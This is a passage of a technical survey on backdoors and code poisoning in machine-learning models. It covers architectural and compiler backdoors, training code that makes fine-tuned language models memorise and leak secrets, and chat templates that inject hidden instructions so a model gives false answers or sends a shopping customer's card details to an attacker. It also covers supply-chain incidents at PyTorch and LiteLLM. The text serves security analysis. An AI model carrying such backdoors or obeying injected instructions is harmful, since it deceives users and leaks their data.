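The lowest score is −3, so the first class gains 4 and ends at 1, ahead of 0 and −1. The same happens for any scores, because the target can't start below the minimum and so always ends at 1 or more, while no other class can be above 0. When $v$ is 0, the target gains nothing. Retraining can't remove this backdoor because the result is the same for every possible set of weights.

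Langford and colleagues sorted architectural backdoors into 12 types according to how they detect the trigger, how the signal travels through the network and whether they target a chosen class. They implemented all 12 in ResNet18 and trained the models on CIFAR-10. Every type achieved a 100% attack success rate without reducing accuracy on clean inputs. With the same random seed, training produced identical weights with and without the backdoor. Ten types needed 6 to 22 extra lines of code. Eleven slowed the model by 3.5% to 8%, but one targeted type made it more than 100 times slower, which any user would notice.

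People who read the code often missed these backdoors. Eleven students at one university, given two minutes to look for suspicious parts in a model definition, identified the backdoor in 37% of cases. The researchers acknowledge that the sample is too small for statistical conclusions, and a careful security review would take much longer than two minutes.

In their survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) describe a literature mostly about targeted misclassification, which shows how quickly targeted versions became standard. They remind readers not to overlook untargeted attacks. Their account of the experiments should be read with care, because they call the 11 students professional reviewers and credit Langford and colleagues with 96.2% attack success after retraining on ImageNet. Langford and colleagues' main experiments used CIFAR-10 and reached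 100%.

The survey is also inconsistent about whether such backdoors exist outside laboratories. A commercial scanner has flagged public models, including SoccerTwos, because their computational graphs contain suspicious branches. Childress and colleagues call findings like these the first confirmed examples of backdoors inserted when a model is exported. Elsewhere they treat the flagged models only as suspicious, because no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger the branches. The second description fits the evidence better.

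### Architectural backdoors in language models

Later papers applied the same idea to models that generate text or images. In *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor*, Miah and Bi (2024) combined a trigger detector with a module that adds noise, and found that the backdoor survived fine-tuning and retraining.

Noise only disrupts a model, but an attacker can also push its output in a chosen direction. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, did this with models that process both images and text. A model represents its input as a long list of numbers at each layer. The altered code changes this representation $\phi$ at one layer:

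$$\tilde{\phi}(x) = \phi(x) + s\,T(x)$$

Here $T(x)$ is 1 if the text contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The vector $s$ points from the average representation of ordinary prompts to the average for prompts that contain what the attacker wants, such as a particular brand. The attacker calculates $s$ in advance from a few examples.

This kind of control is less certain than changing a class score, because the rest of the model still has to turn the shifted representation into an answer. *ShadowLogic* (Schulz, 2025) used a similar vector to make the language models Phi-3 and Llama 3.2 answer requests they would normally refuse, with an attack success rate of 60%.

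Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, call the 2022 designs relatively weak and use the later ones for a different purpose. Servers often run several users' requests through a model as one batch and are supposed to keep them separate. The attacker sends a request containing the trigger, and the altered model copies memory from one position in the batch to another, so the attacker can receive another user's answer or replace it. Copying works every time once the trigger is active. To obtain the other user's question, the attacker has to steer the model into repeating it, which is less reliable. The researchers also found more than 200 public models that accidentally leak some information between requests because of how they compress numbers.

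### ImpNet: a backdoor added by the compiler

Even if an owner writes the model definition, checks every line and trains the model on clean data, the compiled program could still have a backdoor. A model compiler simplifies the trained model's computational graph, for instance by merging two operations into one, plans how to use memory and parallel processors, and then produces machine code. The owner expects the resulting program to compute the same function as the model, but usually cannot prove that it does.

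Clifford and colleagues trace this problem to a 1984 lecture by Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix. Thompson described a compiler that added a backdoor to the program that checks passwords at login. It also detected when it was compiling a new version of itself and added the same malicious code. Someone could read clean source code for both the login program and the compiler, compile everything again, and still get the backdoor.

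ImpNet uses only the simpler half of Thompson's idea, since the malicious compiler alters the models it compiles but doesn't reproduce itself. The researchers changed TVM, a widely used open-source model compiler. Anyone who read the altered source could in principle find the change, but many users install a prebuilt compiler or download a model that someone else has compiled. An attacker might also contribute support for a new kind of hardware to a legitimate compiler project and hide the malicious code in that contribution.

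The altered compiler adds a trigger detector to the graph, along with a few operations that choose between two outputs. If the detector's output $d$ is 0 or 1, the program returns

$$(1-d)\,f(x) + d\,y^*$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's real output and $y^*$ is the attacker's. Multiplication does the job of an "if" statement. Without the trigger, the formula leaves $f(x)$ unchanged.

The trigger is a word repeated in a pattern that the attacker chooses, written as a sequence of ones and zeros such as 1 0 0 1 0 1. A text matches if the same word appears at every position marked 1 and at none marked 0, as in "and tea milk and sugar and". Any word would work in place of "and", because the detector checks only the positions of the repeated word. In one demonstration, a classifier for harmful text labelled a violent threat as harmless because the word "and" appeared at the right intervals.

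Clifford and colleagues measure how hard a trigger is to guess by its entropy, the number of yes-or-no facts someone would need to identify it. The image trigger covers 10 × 10 pixels with three colour values each. Each value either equals a reference value for that colour or differs from it by one step, too little for a person to see. This gives

$$10 \times 10 \times 3 = 300 \text{ bits}$$

or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ possible patterns, far too many to search. For the text trigger, they assume that the word appears seven times at intervals of one to nine words:

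$$\log_2(9^7) \approx 22 \text{ bits}$$

That is about 4.8 million possibilities. The same method arguably gives 19 bits, though, because seven occurrences have only six gaps between them. The sequence doesn't occur anywhere in Wikipedia, so an ordinary test is very unlikely to include it. But someone who knew the kind of pattern to look for could try all 4.8 million possibilities in about 80 minutes, at 1,000 texts a second. The researchers say only that 22 bits would stop a "casual defender".

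ImpNet's attack succeeded 100% of the time on both images and text, with no loss of clean accuracy. These figures follow almost directly from the formula, so they mainly confirm that the altered compiler works as intended. The image trigger is fragile because saving the picture as a compressed JPEG or adding random noise could change the one-step differences it relies on. Retraining doesn't help because the compiler adds the backdoor again the next time the owner compiles the model. Clifford and colleagues conclude that no existing defence reliably stops the attack.

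### An honest compiler and a crafted model

*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) showed that a backdoor can appear during compilation even if nobody has tampered with the compiler. Its attack, DcL-BD, exploits rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

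Compilers reorder and merge operations to make models faster, so a compiled model's outputs differ slightly from the original's. The researchers measured these differences for three image classifiers, using three compilers on both an ordinary processor and a graphics card. The outputs differed by around a millionth or less, and the compiled models chose the same labels as the originals on all 100 test images.

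DcL-BD makes a difference of this size decide the label. The attacker wants the following behaviour:

| | Ordinary input | Input with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Before compilation | Correct label | Correct label |
| After compilation | Correct label | Attacker's label |

The attack divides the model into two parts at an early activation layer, where a neuron passes on a signal only if its value is above a threshold. The attacker designs a trigger that produces unusually high values in the first part, then sets the threshold between the values from the original and compiled versions. For example, if a neuron reaches 2.000001 before compilation and 2.000003 afterwards, a threshold of 2.000002 keeps it off in the original and turns it on in the compiled version. The attacker then trains the second part to give the attacker's chosen label when such neurons are on, and the correct label otherwise.

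Chen and colleagues tested six image classifiers with three compilers (PyTorch's own, TVM and ONNX Runtime) on both kinds of hardware. Before compilation, the trigger worked no better than chance. After compilation, it worked between 96.6% and 100% of the time across the 36 combinations. On ordinary images, the compiled and original versions agreed at least 99.9% of the time, but clean accuracy was up to three points lower than in models without the backdoor.

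The attacker benefits from knowing how the victim will compile the model. Some backdoors also worked with other compilers or hardware, but others didn't. The researchers could restrict a backdoor to a single setting. One succeeded 99.79% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a graphics card, but only at the level of chance in the five other settings. Unlike an architectural backdoor, DcL-BD depends on the weights, and fine-tuning weakened it. On three models, attack success fell from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%, which was still above the level for a clean model.

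The researchers also looked for the same effect in models that had not been built for the attack. They compiled 100 models that they selected from Hugging Face, a large public repository, for their high download counts. They then searched for images on which a model's two highest class scores were almost equal, because a tiny numerical difference can reverse the order of such scores. They replaced the less important pixels in these images with random values and kept the remaining pixels as a trigger if they still changed the label at least 80% of the time. This produced triggers for 31 of the 100 models.

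The researchers found the triggers in these 31 popular models by searching each model. Nobody planted these triggers as backdoors or chose the labels they produce. The triggers are fairly large and resemble the universal adversarial perturbations discussed earlier, except that they exploit the difference between two versions of one model.

DcL-BD is a planted backdoor, but it isn't code poisoning under the tests in the previous section. Clean weights would remove the backdoor, but a fresh official copy of the compiler wouldn't, because the official compiler is what activates it. The attacker therefore belongs with those who publish a malicious pretrained model, and the paper's title puts too much of the blame on the compiler. ImpNet's backdoor, by contrast, is removed by a clean compiler and unaffected by clean weights. Still, a DcL-BD model has no working backdoor until it is compiled, so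 both attacks give an owner reason to test the compiled program.

### Random numbers at run time

Code can also change a model's behaviour while it is running, without altering its weights, architecture or compiled form. You, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DiffusionHijack*, did this to Stable Diffusion, a family of models that generate images from text. Such a model starts with random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's prompt. If the later steps add no new randomness, the starting noise $z$ and the prompt $c$ fully determine the image:

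$$x_0 = f_\theta(z, c)$$

The attack replaces the function that supplies the random numbers, for instance through a malicious software package, with one that returns noise the attacker selected in advance. If the user enters the prompt the attacker expected, the model produces the attacker's image.

On an image-similarity scale where 1 means identical, the attack with a known prompt scored 1.00 in all 100 trials on each of three models. Ordinary images from the same prompt scored about 0.18 on two of the models and 0.40 on the third. The attack also scored 1.00 when later steps added more noise, because it controlled that noise too. The perfect scores are unsurprising, since the same noise and prompt should always give the same picture, which is why many users fix the random seed.

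When the attacker didn't know the prompt, similarity was only 0.22 to 0.28, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 for truly random noise. At the standard setting it was 0.22, not far above the 0.18 for two ordinary images generated from the same prompt. The attacker could therefore influence the image without being able to choose it, although the paper's summary describes the attack as independent of the prompt.

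You and colleagues also report that 98% to 100% of the attacker's images passed an automatic safety check. For the same experiment, they report cosine distances of 2.2 to 2.6 between the prompts and the images, which is doubtful because a cosine distance can't be greater than 2.

DiffusionHijack is code poisoning, because the altered software would affect any clean copy of the model in the same way. It is harder to call it a backdoor, because a backdoored system must produce normal, varied images for every prompt except the attacker's. In the simplest version of DiffusionHijack, every prompt starts from the same noise, so a user who requests the same picture twice gets two identical images. This fault is visible even when nobody uses the attacker's prompt.

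## Malicious model code that makes language models leak training data

Most of the backdoors described so far make a model give wrong answers. Malicious code can also make a model memorise its training data, so that an attacker can recover the data from the model's answers or weights. This is useful when the code runs on a machine isolated from the network, because the attacker can extract the data once the victim releases the model.

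### From hidden bits to numbered records

*Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) demonstrated this kind of theft three years before Shmatikov co-wrote the Blind Attack paper. The attacker supplies the training code but sees neither the data nor the training run.

If the victim publishes the weights, the code can hide training data in them directly. In experiments by Song and colleagues, models with 32-bit weights worked about as well when the last 18 to 22 bits of each weight were replaced with other data. They overwrote the last 22 bits of each weight in a classifier of newsgroup posts with compressed training documents. The classifier then contained 70% of its training set, and its accuracy changed by at most about 0.1 percentage points. Other versions of the attack added a term to the loss that pushed the weights towards values encoding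 the data.

Theft is harder when the attacker can only send inputs and read the resulting labels. For this case, the malicious code adds synthetic images to the training set and uses their labels to spell out the stolen data. With $c$ possible labels, each query returns

$$\lfloor \log_2 c \rfloor \text{ bits}$$

A classifier that labels faces as male or female returns one bit per query, so recovering a greyscale face of 50 × 50 pixels, stored at 4 bits per pixel, takes 10,000 queries. Song and colleagues recovered 17 faces using 170,000 synthetic images, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 97.44% to 96.94%. The code makes the synthetic images by a fixed rule, so the attacker can regenerate them. This version is a backdoor because the images act as triggers, unlike the version that hides bits in the weights, which no input activates.

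A backdoored language model can return a whole training example in one answer. In *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks*, Luzon, Amit and colleagues (2024) altered the training of a 783-million-parameter model so that it linked each stored example to its own numbered query. After fine-tuning on programming tasks, the model returned a program that another language model judged equivalent to the stored one for 96% of 10,000 examples. The model's score on ordinary programming questions fell from 31% to 28%.

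The method worked much less well on general instructions and answers. Luzon and colleagues describe extracting 5,000 of these examples, but only 27% of the outputs met their threshold for a near-perfect match in meaning. Matching the meaning also isn't enough to steal a password, which is useless if one character is wrong.

### How model code finds and stores a secret

In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to recover exact strings from training data, including phone numbers, card numbers and API keys (passwords that programs use to access online services). Such strings do appear in training data. They cite a 2024 inspection in which South Korea's privacy regulator found national ID and credit card numbers in the data of six AI providers.

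The victim is a company that downloads a language model, fine-tunes it on private data and offers the result as an online service. The company writes its own training script, prepares its own data and may keep the training machine offline. But it also runs the code that came with the model, which the attacker wrote. Nearly half of 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face require users to run code supplied with the model. After the service opens, the attacker can send it text and read the answers, like any other customer.

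During fine-tuning, the malicious code does three things:

1. **It finds secrets.** Text reaches the model as tokens, which are numbers that stand for short pieces of text. The code compares them with rules that the attacker wrote in advance, such as a word like "key" close to an equals sign. The attacker knows what a secret might look like but not what it contains.
2. **It ties each secret to a query.** The code numbers the secrets and makes a new training example for each one. The input is an unusual query with an identifier computed from the number, and the correct answer is the secret. The attacker can compute the same identifiers later and try them in order.
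3. **It trains the model on these examples.** The code computes a second loss for them and adds its gradient to the gradient from the company's own data:

$$g = g_{\text{main}} + g_{\text{secret}}$$

The loss value shown to the company excludes the second loss, but the gradient includes it. Training on the second loss changes the weights, so it can still affect the loss values shown later.

A language model may also output a plausible but false phone number, so each answer includes a check code computed from the secret. Suppose the secret is 4715 and the check code is the last digit of the sum of its digits, which is 17, so the code is 7. If the model answers "4716, check 7", the attacker can tell that the answer is wrong, because those digits add up to 18. The real attack uses a cryptographic hash, which is much harder to match by chance. In tests where secrets made up at most 1% of tokens,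 the check accepted no wrong answers. It mistakenly rejected at most 2.72% of answers, when the model reproduced the secret correctly but not its code.

A secret may appear only once in the company's data, and later training could overwrite it. The code therefore keeps a list of the secrets it has found and repeats them. Without this repetition, recovery on medical data fell from 99.75% to zero.

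### The Blind Attack and the theft attack compared

Both attacks add an objective while the victim trains the model. In the Blind Attack, the attacker writes in advance the rule that determines the model's answer to a trigger, whereas in the theft attack the model learns an answer from the victim's data, which the attacker doesn't know until the model outputs it.

| | Blind Attack | Theft attack |
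|---|---|---|
| Location of the malicious code | Loss computation | Model code |
| What the attacker decides in advance | The trigger and how to compute the label | How to recognise secrets and form the queries |
| What the model learns | A second task | A list of queries and secrets |
| How the attack limits harm to the main task | MGDA balances the losses | Only the later layers learn the secrets |
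| What the attacker learns about success | Nothing | Whether each check code matches |

Applying the added training to more layers let the attacker recover more of the secrets but lowered the model's score on its main task. When only the last eight layers learned the secrets, the attacker recovered 14% of them and the model scored 0.162. With the last 14 layers, recovery was 99.75% and the score was 0.157, and with all trainable layers, recovery was 100% and the score was 0.151.

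The two objectives conflicted very little in the version Li and colleagues chose. In a run on medical data, the median cosine between the two gradients was about 0.0005, so they were almost at right angles and a small step along one had almost no effect on the other task. The added gradient typically changed immediate progress on the main task by about 0.6%.

### Recovery in the main experiments

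Li and colleagues ran their main tests on Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Public datasets contain few usable secrets, so they inserted synthetic ones amounting to about 0.37% of all tokens, to match the share of private information naturally found in their email dataset.

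A secret counted as recovered only if every character and the check code were correct:

| Task | Training examples | Planted secrets (approximate) | Secrets recovered | Main-task score, normal | Main-task score, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 6,500 | 170 | 98.38% | 0.622 | 0.616 |
| Answering medical questions | 12,000 | 400 | 100% | 0.166 | 0.162 |
| Writing email subject lines | 14,436 | 850 | 99.08% | 0.241 | 0.234 |

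The programming score is the share of problems solved on the first attempt. The other two scores measure how much the output overlaps with a reference answer. The attack lowered the scores by 1.0%, 2.4% and 2.9% relative to normal fine-tuning. A company would have trouble noticing drops this small without a clean run for comparison.

The attack in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), which works through the weights alone, recovered none of the planted secrets. The attacker trains a model to repeat fine-tuning queries when it receives a special instruction, then publishes it. The victim's fine-tuning supplies new queries for the model to repeat. The comparison shows why control of the code matters here, but it also favours Li and colleagues' attack, because the older one targets ordinary language and wasn't designed for random strings.

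Li and colleagues' attack also worked on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, with recovery between 98.78% and 100%. The effect on main-task performance varied more, from a 1.8% improvement to a 6.0% loss when Mistral-7B was fine-tuned to write programs. On the medical task, the researchers also tried other ways of fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter model. Recovery was 100% when they trained all the weights and 90.4% when they used QLoRA, a version of LoRA that compresses the original model to save memory.

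The attack added 13.8% to training time, much less than the basic Blind Attack did. It used another 134 megabytes of graphics memory, an increase of 0.55%. Li and colleagues calculate that after deployment, the attacker could recover 850 secrets with fewer than 900 queries, even if the victim had trained on eight graphics cards.

### Too many secrets

Recovery fell sharply when the medical data contained more secrets:

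| Secrets as a share of tokens | Recovery, 3-billion-parameter model | Recovery, 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37% | 100% | 99.89% |
| 0.68% | 66.92% | 84.79% |
| 0.82% | 17.08% | 46.77% |

At some point, the total number of stolen secrets may also fall. If the additional tokens came from more secrets of similar length, the smaller model leaked about 400 secrets at the lowest share but only about 150 at the highest. There can't be a fixed limit on how many secrets it leaks, because the same model leaked 99% of about 850 secrets in the email experiment. Making each secret longer reduced recovery less than adding new secrets did.

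This makes the quality of the attacker's rules important. Li and colleagues tested the rules separately on unaltered emails from the energy company Enron. In 18,302 emails that they had not used to develop the rules, the code found 98.86% of the private details, and 87.92% of the passages it selected contained one. But only 27.34% of the passages it selected as passwords or similar credentials were genuine, and only 19.50% of those it selected as postal addresses. The researchers point out that the attacker can discard irrelevant results afterwards. However, the model would still have to memorise them, and they could crowd out real secrets.

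The test on real emails measured only whether the code could find private details. The recovery rates come from synthetic secrets, planted by the same researchers who wrote the rules for finding them. The attack could miss a company's secrets if their format didn't match those rules. Real secrets may also repeat or cluster in ways that make them easier or harder for a model to memorise.

All the models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The attack weakened less on the 8-billion-parameter model as the number of secrets grew, so larger models might be more vulnerable, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Among the defences Li and colleagues tested, DP-SGD stopped the theft but greatly reduced performance on the main task, while a search for the trigger and automated code reviews failed to detect the attack.

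### Stealing training settings and other users' questions

*(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that steals a model's training recipe, which consists of settings such as the learning rate and batch size that companies often keep secret. The researchers estimate that finding a competitive recipe for a model with 7 billion parameters can take up to 20 days of computing on graphics processors. Their malicious code is an extension to the runtime, the software that carries out the model's computations. It reads the settings during training and either writes them into the weights or trains the model to reveal them through code words in its answers to particular questions. The attacker recovered the settings without error in all 19 combinations of model and dataset.

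The same extension can strengthen a backdoor from poisoned data. It detects a hidden mark on a poisoned example, enlarges that example's gradient and repeats it in later batches. One poisoned example was then enough for over 97% attack success on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The attack requires both data poisoning and code poisoning.

The Blind Attack's code already responds to the current gradients when it uses MGDA, so Rahaman and colleagues overstate the difference when they say that earlier attacks, including the Blind Attack, could not react to live training. The runtime extension does have wider access, because it can change gradients and weights directly.

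An attacker can also steal data after training. Küchler and colleagues altered models to mix up requests processed in the same batch, then tested how often an attacker could make a model repeat another user's question. The success rate depended heavily on which layer they altered. Altering the best layer gave a rate of 93% for Gemma-2B, 100% for Qwen2-VL-2B and 99% for Apertus-8B, but altering the worst gave only 7% for Gemma-2B. An attacker could find the best layer by testing each one before releasing the model.

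### Instructions hidden in a chat template

Several other attacks change what a language model writes. *Spinning Language Models* (2021) describes a training-time attack that gives summaries, translations and other text a chosen slant when the input contains a trigger word. The text still scores about as well on standard quality measures, so it can be biased without being obviously wrong.

More recent attacks need no training at all. Many downloaded language models come with a chat template, a small program that converts a conversation into the format the model expects. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, altered this program so that it adds a hidden instruction when the user's message contains a trigger phrase. For a conversation $m$, an original template $T$ and a hidden instruction $\pi$, the altered template returns

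$$T'(m) = \begin{cases} \pi \text{ followed by } T(m) & \text{if the trigger is present} \\ T(m) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Without the trigger, the model receives the same text as before. Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models with an instruction to give plausible but false answers. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 89.6% to 14.8% when the trigger was present. The trigger was an ordinary request for a precise answer, so a user could activate the backdoor without knowing it, as with the "Ed Wood" reviews.

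The same method can steal from users if the model controls other software. In one demonstration, a shopping assistant sent a customer's card details to the attacker in all four trials with the trigger and in none of the three without it. These trials show that the theft is possible, but they are too few to show how often it would succeed. On AgentDojo, a larger test of assistants that use tools, the attack succeeded 61% of the time with Mistral-8B, 69% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Fogel and colleagues attribute Qwen's lower rate to its long reasoning, during which it often concentrated on the user's task or ran out of space.

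*BadTemplate* (2026) also adds instructions through the template. Both attacks are code poisoning, because the altered template would affect a clean copy of the weights in the same way. Retraining the model wouldn't remove the altered template, but replacing the template would remove the backdoor.

Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, moved the malicious code further from the model. Their program changes the model's finished answer if a marker in the program matches a separate settings file. They tested this with 15 models. The user's input doesn't activate the attack, so it isn't a backdoor in the sense used here. The attack also requires a secret key on the machine that runs the program, so publishing the altered files alone won't make it work.

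## How malicious code reaches machine-learning projects

All the code-poisoning attacks described so far depend on someone else running the attacker's code. An attacker can try to arrange that in several ways:

- hijack a real project's release process and publish a malicious version under its name
- publish a package that the victim, or the victim's installer, mistakes for another one
- offer an open-source project a change that contains malicious code, and get it accepted
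- publish a model with remote model code, meaning program files that run on the user's machine when the model loads.

### A confused dependency in PyTorch

In December 2022, PyTorch's experimental "nightly" build for Linux required a package called torchtriton, which contains a compiler for programs that run on graphics cards. PyTorch kept the package on its own server. Someone then used a technique that security researchers call dependency confusion, uploading a different package with the same name to PyPI, the public index from which most Python users install software. The standard installer, pip, gave PyPI priority, so it fetched the stranger's package.

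PyTorch (2022) warned of a malicious package that affected nightly builds installed on Linux with pip between 25 and 30 December. The stable version was not affected. The malicious program ran only if other code loaded the package, which PyTorch did not do by default. It then uploaded environment variables (settings that often include passwords), the keys for logging in to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. PyTorch learned of the package on the afternoon of 30 December. According to Wiz (2022), a cloud security company, the uploader denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data.

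The stranger's package replaced a real compiler component. The ImpNet attack requires roughly the same access to a compiler, although it altered a different one.

Users can install a malicious dependency by mistake, for instance by misspelling a package's name. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes most malware on the index as new packages that either have names resembling those of existing packages or are promoted in the hope that someone will install them. People create 700 to 800 new projects there every day, so checking them all is hard. Hijacked releases are rarer, but they go straight to people who already use the package.

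### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that programs use to send requests to many companies' AI models. On 24 March 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI. FutureSearch (2026) pointed out that version 1.82.8 had no matching release on the project's GitHub page.

LiteLLM said in its *Security Update* (2026) that it believed the attacker got in through Trivy, a security scanner that ran in its build system. BoostSecurity (2026) reports that a group called TeamPCP had published a poisoned version of Trivy five days earlier. If LiteLLM is right, the attacker used Trivy to get the credentials to publish unsafe software.

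Published accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM reported about 40 minutes, but PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI imposed the quarantine and published the time each step took. LiteLLM also warned anyone who had installed the package during a period of more than five hours.

PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installations a week, or about 1,700 a minute, which would give about 258,000 in 152 minutes. The malicious downloads equalled about 46% of that number, and PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installations fetched the latest version instead of a specified one. There were probably far fewer victims than downloads, because automated systems install the same package repeatedly.

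The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords and login keys. Version 1.82.8 also added a startup file that ran whenever a Python program started in the same installation. Most training programs are written in Python, so if a company had installed LiteLLM alongside its training software, the attacker's code would have run inside the training program even if that program never used LiteLLM.

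PyPI received 13 reports from users, the first 79 minutes after the upload. The security company Trend Micro attributes the discovery to a bug that made the malware start new processes endlessly until the machine crashed. The company argues that nobody would have noticed a better-written version. That may be too pessimistic, since PyPI also works with researchers who regularly scan its packages.

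### The official pipeline in October 2026

The March attacker bypassed LiteLLM's release pipeline, the automated system that builds and publishes new versions. In October, an attacker took control of it. LiteLLM confirms that its own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version 1.107.0. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, an account by two of the company's employees, describe how this happened:

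1. On 27 May, LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The company removed the file but forgot to cancel the key.
2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the tool and steal a token, a kind of digital pass, that gave full control of LiteLLM's GitHub repositories. With this access, the attacker also stole the tokens of two engineers.
3. On 21 October, the attacker made the pipeline take its code from another repository. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens and Hijack Release* (2026) gives its name as "Berri-AI/litellm", which differs from the real one by a hyphen.
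4. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

Approval normally required a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule earlier that week so it could publish more often. Jensen and Wang add that the attacker had enough access to remove the rule anyway.

The signature on the malicious version was genuine. It showed that LiteLLM's pipeline had built the package, but the pipeline had built it from the wrong code.

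The package was on PyPI for about 1 hour and 43 minutes, and ready-made installations containing it stayed online for nearly an hour longer. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the attack 26 minutes after the package appeared, according to The Hacker News. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026).

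The malware again stole credentials. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists passwords saved in browsers and keys to AI companies' services among them. The malware also used a startup file, so it ran with every Python program. LiteLLM says the malware could load tools for running further code remotely. Press reports call this a backdoor, in the older sense of a hidden way into a computer, not a backdoor in a model.

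### Closer to the training code

LiteLLM sends requests to models but does not train them. Attackers have also hijacked PyTorch Lightning, a library that runs the training loop for its users, with malicious versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 dating from 30 April 2026. The library handles the loss on every training step, so an attacker who controlled its code would be well placed to carry out a Blind Attack, but the reported payload stole credentials.

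Less than two weeks later, on 11 May, researchers discovered a campaign that had compromised more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages. According to LiteLLM, which was not affected, one of the Python packages was version 2.4.6 of mistralai. Programs use mistralai to access the models of the French company Mistral AI.

These incidents support the premise that an attacker can get code onto machines used to train models. A quick quarantine limits how many people install a malicious package, but installed copies keep running until someone removes them. Fine-tuning a model can take only a few hours, so a malicious release could still affect a finished model even if PyPI removes it the same day.

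### Harmful contributions

There is less evidence that an attacker could persuade maintainers to accept poisoned training code. The October attacker first tried and failed to get approval for the change that redirected LiteLLM's pipeline, then used the owner's stolen token to make the change without approval. Jensen and Wang attribute the failure to strict limits on approvals in that repository, so the attempt provides little evidence about whether a reviewer would recognise malicious code.

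Reviewers could miss a malicious change to a loss function because it can look like ordinary mathematics and doesn't need to contact another computer or open a private file.

A proposed change can also do harm before anyone accepts it. Many projects run automated programs on each proposal, and PyPI warns that attackers have used text as ordinary as a proposal's title to make these programs execute commands. An attacker who obtains publishing credentials this way can skip review and hijack a release.

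### How common remote model code is

An attacker who uses remote model code does not have to break into anything. They can copy a popular model, change its code and upload the result as an improved version. They can also steal the account of a publisher whom people already trust. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, describe both possibilities and count the repositories that include such code on five platforms:

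| Platform | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |

The total is 46,097 repositories, about 1.9% of those on the five platforms. Some may be duplicates, because OpenCSG added a feature in 2024 for copying repositories from elsewhere. The researchers identified most of the repositories by a tag or by the names of their files. They judged that 67,009 of the 128,487 Python files could run when a user loads the model.

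The number of repositories with custom code created on Hugging Face each month rose from fewer than 100 in late 2022 to 4,898 in April 2025. Siddiq and colleagues link the peaks to major model releases, which prompt many people to publish their own variants. About 64% of the repositories with custom code are for generating text.

The 1.74% share and the earlier figure from Li and colleagues, nearly half of 60 leading text-generation models, measure different things. Siddiq and colleagues counted every repository, including many that hardly anyone uses, while Li and colleagues looked only at the most popular models of one type. Li and colleagues also included models whose code comes from a separate repository. They don't list the 60 models or explain how they chose them, so their figure is a rough indication. It is still probably the more relevant of the two for someone about to fine-tune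 a popular language model.

Users normally have to change a setting before remote model code can run. In online discussions that Siddiq and colleagues studied, many developers wrongly believed that the setting only let the software load descriptive information about the model. Hugging Face warns users about the setting and scans uploads for known malware. None of the five platforms fully isolates model code from the rest of the user's machine.

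Siddiq and colleagues also searched the repositories for known signs of malware. On Hugging Face, 2,562 repositories produced at least one match, but about 83% of the matches were for a 3D graphics file format. The researchers don't regard the results as clear evidence of malicious code. These figures show only how many models give an attacker an opportunity.

### Has anyone used code poisoning outside a laboratory?

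There appears to be no documented case in which a malicious package changed what a model learned. The closest is a claim by Childress and colleagues that the security company Protect AI had confirmed backdoors in exported models. As discussed earlier, that claim rests on suspicious branches that nobody has publicly shown how to trigger.

Security researchers took the October malware apart and described how it stole credentials. They would probably have noticed a component that altered a loss function, so the lack of evidence for one in the packages described above is fairly informative. However, researchers can't tell from the package what else the attacker did with the tools for running code remotely.

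The usual response to such incidents would not uncover a poisoned model either. In March, LiteLLM told affected users to replace their credentials, look for the startup file and check which versions they had installed. This advice is sensible for credential theft, but it would give users no reason to examine or retrain a model they had trained while the malicious version was installed.

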